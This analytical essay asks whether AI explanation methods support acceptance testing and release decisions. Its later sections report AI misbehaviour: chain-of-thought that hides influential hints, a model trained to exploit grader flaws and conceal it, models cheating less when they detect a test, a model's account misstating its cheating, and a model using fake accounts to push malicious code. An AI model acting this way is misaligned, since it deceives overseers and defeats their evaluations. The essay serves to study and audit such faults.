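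Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on trained networks, using five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They varied individual features to see which affected the output, then checked whether the attributions identified those features. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods, including plain gradients and LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image test was demanding because the researchers judged the attributions for single pixels, whereas a tester looking for a hospital tag only needs to notice a patch of many pixels.

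Their alternative is to query the model repeatedly. For one feature, the tester makes *n* random changes of up to δ and flags the model if any of them has a large enough effect. If *L* is the fastest rate at which the output can change, the chance of detecting an effect of size ε is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ.

With *L* = 1, changes of up to 5% and an effect of 1%, five queries give a 92% chance of detecting the effect, and the method raises no false alarms. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that testing ten pixels of a watermark together takes roughly 20,000 queries. Repeated queries are therefore a good way to check a suspected mark, but a tester can't use them to search an entire image for unknown ones.

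### Better-looking maps and better models

If clean maps were a reliable sign of soundness, training a model to produce cleaner maps should make it sounder. Dembinsky and colleagues tested this in their 2026 study of clothes on unrelated backgrounds. Explanation-guided training adds a term to the usual prediction error and minimises

prediction error + λ × explanation error,

where the explanation error measures how far the attribution map departs from an outline of the garment, and λ sets how much this matters. The researchers compared this approach with a more direct one, which also trained the model on pictures showing the garment alone.

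Training on the maps improved them much more than it improved the models. It raised the share of importance that fell on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on garments alone improved the maps less but raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

Researchers used a combination of methods to train one network on pictures in which a coloured patch agreed with the type of garment 95% of the time. The network's accuracy improved on pictures where the patch no longer predicted the garment, so it had become less reliant on the patch. Its explanation maps also shifted towards the garment. But when the researchers altered the regions that the maps ranked as important, the effects matched the maps less well than before training. They think the training had changed the maps more than it had changed the model's behaviour.

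This matters to a buyer who makes clean maps a condition of sale. A vendor could meet the condition by training on the maps, without intending to deceive, and this would make the maps weaker evidence. A tester could then use a different explanation method. In the study, the improvement from training on plain gradients carried over strongly to related methods, but less to LIME, SHAP and a method that covers parts of the image. However, the images were artificial, and the improvement might carry over more evenly with other ways of guiding the training.

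A clean map might also be the wrong requirement. In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) examined the common assumption that a sound classifier concentrates on the object and an unsound one on the background. They generated six sets of artificial images of 82 kinds of German traffic sign, with 41,000 training images in each set.

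In three sets, each sign appeared in its most likely surroundings. For example, wildlife warnings appeared in the countryside and warnings about children in towns. In the other three, the researchers chose the surroundings at random. Within each group of three, one set showed every sign head-on, one varied the camera angle moderately and one varied it widely. The researchers could therefore change the link between sign and background without changing anything else, which is almost impossible with real photographs.

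Sielemann and colleagues found that the importance of the background can reflect complex properties of the training data and task, as well as how well the network has learned. They had expected camera angle to affect this importance, because a network might use a sign's edge to estimate how the view distorts it. A network may also need to separate a sign from its background to recognise its shape. A tester who rejected networks because their explanations highlighted the area around a sign could therefore raise false alarms. Even actual reliance on the background may be legitimate, since wildlife warning signs mostly stand in the countryside.

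### Readers who do not object to the cue

An explanation that faithfully shows a spurious cue can still fail to reveal the problem if the reader accepts the cue. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) asked 59 people to rate a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. The AI explained each decision by showing five other pictures it treated as similar. The AI had used the background if all five had the same one as the original, but not if the backgrounds varied.

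The researchers independently varied whether the five pictures matched the original in four features: the person's distance from the tracks, the person's direction, the person's action, and the background. The first three are relevant to danger, but the background is not because all the pictures came from one railway testing site. Participants rated how well the AI had done its job from 0 to 100.

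| Feature | Average rating if it matched in all five pictures | Average rating if it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants should have rated the AI lower when the background always matched, but they rated it slightly higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. Of the 59 participants, 40 rated the AI about the same either way, 14 rated it higher with matching backgrounds and five rated it higher with varied ones. When the distance varied, so that the AI seemed to be ignoring the most important feature, participants gave significantly higher ratings if the background matched.

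They had also received a warning in an instruction video that explanatory pictures could be too similar to the original, and that this raised doubts about whether the AI would cope with other images.

Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have answered an easier question, whether each feature was relevant to danger, and so ignored the background without asking whether the AI had ignored it too. An acceptance tester told to list everything the system uses might do better, because an identical background in six pictures is easy to see. Real cues may be harder to see. For instance, the pictures might all come from rural areas or show sunny weather without repeating a scene.

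The participants were novices, and the study used still pictures and a simulated AI. Müller and Klausing also cite earlier studies in which similar explanations helped people find faults. In those studies, a small patch could show the cue by itself, as with a watermark on a medical image, whereas participants viewing the railway pictures had to infer the cue from what was repeated across whole scenes.

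### Catching wrong answers

Explanations might still help readers by making an AI's mistakes easier to spot. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with university students.

In the first, 27 students had to work out the missing picture in visual patterns. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, and they could change their own answer each time. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but hardly changed their confidence. The explanation then raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a scale from 1 to 5, but did not improve their accuracy, which was 48.8% afterwards.

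In the second experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave similar puzzles to 100 students in five groups of 20. One group worked without AI, and the other four used an AI that got four of the ten puzzles wrong. When the AI was wrong, students who read explanations written by a language model rejected its answer and found the right one 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the probability that the AI gave each option. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.055), so the experiment doesn't establish that explanations hid the AI's errors.

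Explanations clearly helped in the third experiment. Eighty students answered logical reasoning questions from an American law school admission test, again with an AI that was wrong on four questions out of ten.

| What students saw with the AI's answer | Accepted correct answers | Corrected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |
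| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Cohen and colleagues think one reason may be that the questions and explanations were both verbal, so students could check one against the other. They could not separate this factor from other differences between the experiments, which used different AI models and tasks.

A tester looking at heat maps of X-rays is probably more like the puzzle solvers, since an X-ray contains no written argument to check. Even the best group in the third experiment left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that showing people the inner workings of a readable model did not help them correct its serious mistakes. Spurious cues should be even harder to catch, because a tester would often have to object to the reason for a correct answer.

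### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre, identified 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 used terms in their titles or abstracts that suggested tests with people, such as "user evaluation". The researchers read those papers and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, included tests of their explanations on people. An announcement by MIT Lincoln Laboratory gives the number as 126.

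The true share of papers that report user studies is probably higher. Suh and colleagues read only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts matched their search terms, so they would have missed user studies described in other words or only in the body of a paper. They also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five evaluated explanations with users. But they say that even if their search had missed nine out of ten such studies, the share would be only 7%.

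The quality of the tests is a more serious concern for acceptance testing. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not say how many people took part. Many recruited students although the intended users were doctors, pilots or security experts. Many also asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, which does not measure whether they missed spurious cues.

### Calibrating a method on planted cues

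Defenders of explanations can reply that no test is perfect and that testers can use an imperfect test if they know its error rates. Doctors, for example, use blood tests that miss some cases of disease. A laboratory could measure an explanation method's error rates in blinded tests on many models, some with planted cues.

This also answers part of Bilodeau and colleagues' argument. Their theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible model, unless the user adds assumptions about the data or the training. Calibration estimates how often a procedure works on models trained in a certain way, without guaranteeing that it works on every model.

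Researchers already have some of the materials for testing explanations. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places simple shapes on busy backgrounds from *Where's Waldo?* pictures. Each shape appears on the same range of backgrounds, so the background can't help a model identify the shape, and a map that highlights the background is wrong. This is a good test for false alarms, which were a problem in the 2022 study. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) points out weaknesses in existing tests of this kind. Some define which features matter for a whole dataset instead of for each decision, and others check where a map places importance but not how much. Tests of maps alone also leave out the reader, who may miss a cue that the map shows.

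As an invented example, suppose a laboratory trains 60 models with planted cues and 60 without. Radiologists using heat maps pass six of the faulty models and reject six of the sound ones, so the miss rate *m* and the false-alarm rate *a* are both 10%. After a clean report, the odds that a model is faulty are

odds before the test × *m* / (1 − *a*).

If a fifth of submitted models are faulty, as in the earlier example, the odds of a fault before the test are 1 to 4. A clean report multiplies those odds by 0.1/0.9, which reduces the risk that the model is faulty from 20% to about 2.7%. With only 60 faulty models, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 4% to 20%, but even at 20% the risk would fall to about 5%.

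A buyer could then say that a particular procedure, used by similar readers, misses about one in ten cues of the kind the laboratory planted. This would be much more informative than a clean map with no known miss rate, and it would let the buyer compare explanations with other tests of similar cost.

The buyer could not conclude that the model uses no spurious cue. The measured rate would not apply to a model that relies on its cue more weakly than the laboratory's models did, or to test images that don't contain the cue. The rate would also be too optimistic if the vendor had trained the model to produce clean maps.

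The kind of cue matters most. Suppose the laboratory planted only visible tags, but half of the faulty models submitted in practice rely on diffuse cues such as blur, and the radiologists miss 90% of those. The overall miss rate is then 50%, and a clean report reduces the risk from 20% to only about 12%. The laboratory could also plant diffuse cues and measure the miss rate for each kind, but it would still have to estimate how common each kind is among real systems, which it can't learn from planted cues.

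## Can explanations of language models support a release decision?

An X-ray classifier outputs only a diagnosis, so a tester needs a separate method to explain it. A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and researchers have tools that search its internal activity for patterns resembling human concepts. Both kinds of explanation could help the developer decide whether to release the model, before any buyer runs an acceptance test.

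The possible cues are also more varied. A language model that answers questions, writes code, and operates a computer might rely on a remark by the user, the order of the options, or a sign that somebody is testing it.

### Planting a hint in the prompt

Researchers can measure how often written reasoning leaves out a cue by adding a step to the insertion test:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
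2. Ask again, with a hint in the prompt that points to a particular option.
3. Keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer.
4. Check whether the written reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The acknowledgement rate is

P(reasoning acknowledges the hint | the hint changed the answer).

A tester who reads the reasoning behind one changed answer will miss the hint with a probability of one minus this rate. The researchers choose the cue here, so they know what the reasoning should mention, whereas *UNMASK* searches for cues that nobody has named.

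Turpin and colleagues ran an influential early experiment of this kind in 2023. They biased the prompts, for example by ordering the options in the worked examples so that the right one always came first, or by adding a suggested answer. The bias changed the models' answers and lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The written explanations gave reasons for the new answers but did not mention the bias.

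Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested two of these, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. It used six kinds of hint, including a suggested answer, a visual pattern, an answer in the question's metadata and information that the prompt presented as improperly obtained. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used the same six kinds on 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each kind, and the hints influenced 10,276 answers.

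| Model | Study | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chen and colleagues | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chen and colleagues | 39% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of the 12) | Young | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of the 12) | Young | 89.9% |

The rate varied widely among Young's models, and model family and training method predicted it better than size did. A buyer therefore can't assume that a larger model gives a more complete account of its reasoning. Longer reasoning isn't necessarily more complete either, since Chen and colleagues found that reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer.

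The rates also depend on the method used to identify acknowledgements. Young applied three automatic classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that suggested an answer, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Small differences between models or between studies may therefore come from the classification method.

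A tester who sees only a model's final answers has much less evidence of whether it relied on a hint than one who also sees its reasoning. In a simpler count based on keywords, models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. Young infers that the models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. The gap could also arise because final answers are usually short and leave out most of the reasoning.

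### Reading many answers

Even a low acknowledgement rate could be enough for an acceptance tester, who can read many answers and needs only one clear acknowledgement to suspect a cue. If a model mentions the hint in a quarter of the answers that the hint changes, independently each time, the chance of at least one mention in ten changed answers is 1 − 0.75¹⁰ = 94%. But the tester does not know which answers changed. If the cue changes one answer in 20, the tester has to read about 200 answers to see ten changed ones, and still has to notice a passing remark in one of them.

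The calculation does not hold if the model consistently omits a certain kind of cue, and two results suggest that this happens with the kind that matters most here. Chen and colleagues rewarded models during training for answers that followed a hint. The models learned to exploit the hint, but their reasoning usually mentioned it less than 2% of the time. At that rate, the chance of seeing a mention in ten changed answers would fall to at most 18%. A hospital tag is much more like this hint than like a remark that appears once in a prompt, because a model learns to rely on the tag when training rewards it for doing so.

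The second result comes from an experiment, described by Young, in which Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles with hints. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. On a held-out test, a spurious cue is a helpful hint, because in the X-ray example it leads to the right answer nine times out of ten.

Some evidence also favours written reasoning. Feng and colleagues found that models trained to reason in writing were substantially more faithful than ordinary language models, though the only cue they tested was a suggested answer. Baker and colleagues argue that monitors can learn a lot from reasoning that doesn't perfectly reflect the model's computation, as long as it tends to reveal the behaviour they are looking for. That seems right for a tester who wants to find possible cues to test further, but it doesn't help one who has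 read the reasoning and found none.

### How written steps lose their effect on the answer

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied why written reasoning becomes unfaithful, using a task simple enough for them to control everything. They trained small networks from scratch on two million sums, each with one written step. For example:

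2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

The numbers wrap around after 96, as hours do on a clock, so −1 becomes 96. A network can calculate the answer from the written step, 18 − 19, or ignore that step and calculate it from the original question. Both methods give 96, so checking that the steps are consistent with the answer cannot show which one the network used.

An intervention can show whether a network uses the written step. If the researchers replace the 18 with 50, a network that uses the step answers 31, while one that ignores it still answers 96.

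To find out what determines the choice, the researchers replaced some numbers in the training data with random ones, either in the question or in the written step, but left the answers correct. When few of the written steps contained errors, the networks learned to use them. Above a critical error rate, they learned to ignore the steps but still wrote them. At moderate error rates, a network first used the written step, then entered a mixed phase, and finally ignored the step, so more training made its reasoning less faithful.

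Below the threshold, the networks kept using the written step even when it was somewhat less reliable than the question. Wang and colleagues think this is because answering from the written step takes one operation instead of the two needed to answer from the question, and training favours the simpler rule. Their finding that harder questions made the networks more faithful supports this explanation.

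These networks had three layers and wrote one step, so the thresholds are weak evidence about commercial models. The intervention is more widely useful. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut short, corrupted or paraphrased the written reasoning of Claude models, and found that the reasoning's effect on the answer varied substantially between tasks. A tester could do the same on the tasks a buyer cares about. But this checks only whether the answer depends on the written steps. If a hint determines which steps the model writes, the answer may depend on all of them even though none mentions the hint.

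Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, instead look inside the model for signs of unfaithful reasoning. Their method, VERITAS, translates the activity of successive layers into words at each point in the written reasoning, then uses a classifier to detect where the reasoning stops being faithful. They report that it generalises to other datasets and model designs. The classifier's accuracy is limited by the quality of the labels it learns from, and Young's three methods often disagreed about which reasoning was faithful.

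### Sparse autoencoders

The individual units of a neural network, its neurons, rarely correspond to one concept each. A sparse autoencoder redescribes their activity as a sum of components called features, of which there are many more than neurons but only a few active at once. If *x* is the list of numbers that some part of the model produces for a word, the autoencoder writes it as

*x* = Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) · *v*ᵢ + *b* + ε(*x*).

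Here *v*ᵢ is a direction that stands for feature *i*, *f*ᵢ(*x*) is how active the feature is, *b* is a constant, and ε(*x*) is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ Σ |*f*ᵢ(*x*)|.

The second term penalizes every active feature, so most features stay at zero. People then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and label the feature, for example as "words about women".

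In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a small language model, with 64 times as many features as *x* has numbers. Online workers rated the features as significantly easier to interpret than neurons. The part that the features did not capture, ε(*x*), accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in the model's activity. A tester who inspected only the features would miss a spurious cue in that part.

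A label describes what activates a feature, which doesn't show whether the model uses it. The researchers therefore estimated each feature's effect on the output:

effect = *m*(feature switched off) − *m*(feature left alone),

where *m* is a measure of the output, such as the error on the right answer. There are too many features to switch off one at a time, so they approximated the effects with gradients and kept the features with the largest ones. They call the resulting network of features a circuit.

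### Professors and nurses

Marks and colleagues used this method to find and remove a spurious cue. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the profession perfectly. Neither a held-out test on similar data nor a comparison of subgroups could have shown whether the classifier relied on gender.

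The researchers found that 67 features accounted for much of the classifier's performance. They looked at the texts that activated each feature and the words it made more likely, and judged 55 irrelevant to the task. Many of those 55 promoted language associated with women. The researchers switched off all 55, and in one version also retrained the classifier on the same one-sided data. They then tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

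| Classifier | Profession correct | Answer matches gender | Profession correct, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data, for comparison | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignored gender would match gender about half the time, so removing the features almost eliminated the dependence. The researchers' judgement worked as well as selecting features with the balanced data. When they used that data to find the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender, removing those also gave 88.5%. The same procedure with neurons reached only 75.5%, and the researchers understood individual neurons so poorly that they gave up judging them by hand.

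This is among the more encouraging results for any kind of explanation in acceptance testing, because the method needed neither a suspected cue nor examples that separated gender from profession. The result also does not rest on an assumption that the labels are faithful, since removing mislabelled features would not have made the classifier accurate on female professors and male nurses.

But the researchers chose gender as the cue, so the experiment was not blinded. They did not examine a classifier that ignored gender, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Someone might find dozens of irrelevant-looking features in a classifier trained on balanced data too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warned that autoencoders can find plausible features even in untrained networks. The classifier they tested also relied on gender as strongly as the data allowed, whereas a commercial model may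 rely on a cue only occasionally.

Size is another obstacle. In a separate analysis of grammar, Marks and colleagues measured how much of the model's performance a circuit *C* explains as

(*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅)),

where *M* is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every component held at its average. They kept one circuit small enough for people to label, with 86 components, and it scored 0.21. About four-fifths of the model's performance on that task therefore lay outside what they had read. Fewer than 100 components could explain most of the performance on average, but this was a narrow task in a tiny model. The largest model that Young tested has almost 10,000 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M.

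### A fault planted for auditors

Anthropic researchers came closer to a blinded acceptance test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit errors in the automated graders that score models during training, even where this made its answers worse, and to conceal this aim. Four teams who did not know the aim then tried to discover it. Three succeeded, using techniques including sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and read its replies, failed.

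This is good evidence that access beyond a model's outputs can reveal a fault that is not apparent from the outputs alone. A buyer usually has no more access than the fourth team. But the comparison does not isolate the value of internal inspection, because the successful teams could also search the training data. One faulty model and four teams are also too few to estimate how often such faults would be missed. Finally, the teams knew there was a fault to find, whereas a company about to release a model does not know whether there is one.

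Calibrating such audits, like calibrating heat maps, would require many faulty models and many sound ones. Even then, faults that researchers deliberately train into a model may leave clearer traces than faults that arise by accident.

### When the test itself is the cue

A language model may behave well because something in the prompt indicates a test. This sign works like a spurious cue because it is present during the assessment, when the model behaves well, and absent in use. More tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem, just as more films from the first hospital would not reveal that a model relies on the tag.

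peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, checked for this with what amounts to an insertion test. The models worked on a task designed to tempt them into cheating, and in half of the comparison the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Without the line, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time. With it, the rate was 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the line made little difference, with rates of 57% and 53%.

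Until then, Fable 5.2 had looked more honest than other models, cheating in about 10% of attempts across a wider set of such tasks, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark that had an exploitable flaw. peralice stresses that the findings are tentative, after only a couple of days' work, and they concern one inserted line in one environment.

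The written account also nearly hid the fault. An automated grader had marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, but after reading the model's account of them, peralice at first thought the grader was wrong. Only a comparison with the code revealed that the account gave slightly different numbers, which made the solutions look legitimate.

The UK's AI Security Institute evaluated several Claude models in 2026, and during one evaluation Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute agree that newer models behaved better but disagree on whether the reason is improved training or awareness of the evaluation. The behaviour looks the same either way, so inspecting a model's internals could provide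 evidence on this question that a behavioural test cannot easily supply.

### Internal inspection before a release

Anthropic used internal inspection for this purpose in 2025. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports the tests made before release, describes how researchers found internal patterns associated with the model recognising that it is being tested. When they suppressed these patterns and reran some of the tests, the model misbehaved more often in some cases, so part of its good behaviour had depended on the patterns. As with the horse classifier's copyright tag, researchers used an explanation to identify a possible cue and then confirmed it by intervening.

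The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026 together with Fable 5.2, describes a broader procedure. An investigator reviews each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, using tools that read the model's internal activity. A judge then scores how far the model treated the situation as a test, from 1 to 10. Scores from 2 to 5 mean that the evidence is weak or unconnected to anything the model did. A score of 6 or higher means that the internal evidence links the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice.

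| Model | Transcripts scored 6 or higher |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, recognition changes the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because the audit's other results could stand if suppressing the recognition changed nothing important, but a buyer would have to discount them if it made the model much worse. The 43% alone does not show which is the case.

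The percentages also depend on the procedure's errors. An investigator might read too much into the internal evidence, as people do with heat maps, or fail to recognise a pattern that did affect a choice. Unless testers calibrate the procedure on transcripts where the answer is known, they can't tell whether the rise from 32% to 43% reflects a change in the models or in how readily the judge gives a high score. A tester can still learn more from the procedure than from the models' outputs, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

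### What the release decisions rested on

Internal inspection is only one part of the case for releasing a model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. One of its main claims is that severe misalignment which affects a model's behaviour widely, and which nobody has noticed, is very unlikely. Four supporting claims appeal to:

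- experience with earlier Anthropic models,
- experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment,
- the particular training that the current models received,
- the assessment of the models' alignment.

The last of these most resembles an acceptance test. The second comes closest to the calibration that explanation methods lack, because it involves deliberately created faults. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would weaken the alignment assessment in particular.

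Anthropic's overall judgement changed that summer. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, three weeks later, kept the rating at low and referred back to the August report. Anthropic therefore changed the rating because of things models had already done, at a time when it had been inspecting their internals before releases for about a year.

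METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, had warned about the alignment assessment in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. However, it thought that the model's recognition of tests might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and concluded that similar behaviour might remain undetected. A miss rate would count such missed faults, but a few known cases do not show how many others there were.

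METR asked Anthropic to investigate whether a model recognizes tests and whether it obscures misaligned reasoning. It also said it was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer can reasonably use that evidence, but an acceptance tester can't, because it exists only after the release.

In METR's review of the August report, published on 20 October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave a best guess that the risk was low. They based this more on the models' limited capabilities than on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published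 evidence suggested.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not test the models or the inspection tools. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed none, and the reviewers changed no conclusions during that process.

Their reasoning gives explanations a small role in the decision. The argument that a model is incapable of catastrophic harm would support its release even if nobody could tell whether it was misaligned. This argument weakens as models become more capable, and Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

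## What to do when a system's reasoning exceeds human understanding

An acceptance rule that requires a full explanation of a system's reasoning may exclude the systems that perform best, because nobody can fully explain them. But without that requirement, testers lose one of their ways to find hidden faults.

At a conference in Washington in December 2025, Joe Chapa, the US Air Force's director of innovation, argued against requiring full explainability. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, he said that generative AI models had grown more complex faster than the tools for explaining them had improved, so the requirement would rule out every generative AI tool of about the last five years. He would rely instead on governance, guardrails and risk management, with senior leaders taking responsibility for the risks they accept.

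This proposal establishes who is responsible for a fault, but it doesn't help find faults. A leader who accepts a risk still needs an estimate of its size, which has to come from tests, explanations or experience with the system in service.

### Three obstacles to explanation

One obstacle is that a system's reasoning can be too long for a person to follow, even when each step is simple. If a network performs 100 million multiplications to classify an image, a person doing one per second without sleeping would need more than three years to work through them. Machines can sometimes do the checking. In 1976 Appel and Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a program that worked through nearly 2,000 cases, and in 2005 Gonthier completed a version of the proof that a computer could verify in full. Mathematicians can trust the result without reading every case because the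 theorem defines exactly what the program must check, whereas a claim such as "this X-ray film shows disease" has no such exact definition.

Another obstacle is vocabulary. A network may respond to a combination of brightness differences that no word describes. A reader would have to learn a new concept to understand it, so more time alone would not help.

The third obstacle is omission. As Rudin argued, a short account of a complicated model must differ from it somewhere. This seems to be a theoretical limit on explanation, and a counting argument makes it exact. Suppose a rule takes ten yes-or-no facts about a patient and answers "disease" or "healthy". There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patients, and a rule can answer either way for each, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. But there are at most 2⁸⁰⁰ texts of 100 characters, at eight bits each. So in any language, nearly all the rules have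 no 100-character description of their own.

But training does not pick rules at random from all possible ones, and the tag reader's whole rule can be stated in a short sentence. A tester also rarely needs the full explanation that Chapa considers out of reach. Whether the answer ever changes when only the tag changes is a yes-or-no question, however complicated the rule is.

Finding that answer can still be hard. With ten facts, the tester can compare all 512 pairs of patients who differ only in the tag, but the number of pairs doubles with each additional fact. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of a common kind of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large network, though some networks may be easy to check.

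Theory therefore rules out short, complete explanations of most possible rules, but it doesn't rule out answers to specific questions about a particular model. The vocabulary obstacle is more serious for acceptance testing, because a tester can't ask about a cue that people can neither see nor name.

### Race in X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) studied a cue of this kind in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. Radiologists generally believed that nobody could tell a patient's race from a medical image. The researchers used nine collections of images to train standard neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The networks' AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98 on chest X-rays from collections they had not trained on, 0.87 and 0.90 on two outside collections of chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms.

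The researchers then tried to find out how the networks predicted race. In some tests they predicted it from a suspected cue alone, and in others they removed information from the X-rays.

| Suspected cue | Test | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | These two alone | 0.61 |
| Diseases | Diagnoses alone | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diseases and body size | All of these, without images | 0.65 at most |
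| Bone density | X-rays with the brightest areas dimmed | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Regions highlighted by heat maps | X-rays with those regions covered | At least 0.67 |
| Fine detail | Blurred X-rays | 0.64 to 0.72 |

Covering or blurring parts of the image made the predictions worse, but no alteration eliminated the networks' ability to predict. When the researchers filtered out everything except fine detail, networks still did well on pictures that radiologists could not even recognise as X-rays. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, divided each X-ray into nine squares. Removing any one square made almost no difference, and a network given only one square had an AUC between 0.60 and 0.88.

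This was a demanding test for heat maps because the cue was real and diffuse, and nobody involved knew what it was. The maps did not identify it, as no region consistently accounted for the predictions, and Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate any feature that did.

Diseases could explain part of the original result. When the researchers trained a network on data with an equal distribution of diseases, its AUC was only 0.75, though this may be because balancing the data left too few films to learn from.

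### Whether diagnostic models use race

Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease and trained only a new final layer to predict race, leaving the rest unchanged. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86, so the network's internal activity contained information about race. This does not show that the network used race to diagnose disease. But they warn that if such a model relied on this information and misdiagnosed Black patients as a result, radiologists looking at the same films could not tell.

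*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) summarises later evidence that is more reassuring. Glocker and colleagues found about as much information about race in a network trained on ordinary photographs as in networks trained to detect a single disease, so learning to diagnose had added little or none. Earlier research had found that standard models missed disease more often in Black patients, but this gap tended to disappear once Glocker and colleagues accounted for differences in age, sex and disease.

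The question is still open. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* describes 2024 research suggesting that diagnostic models may use race, sex and age as shortcuts.

### What the invisible cue may be

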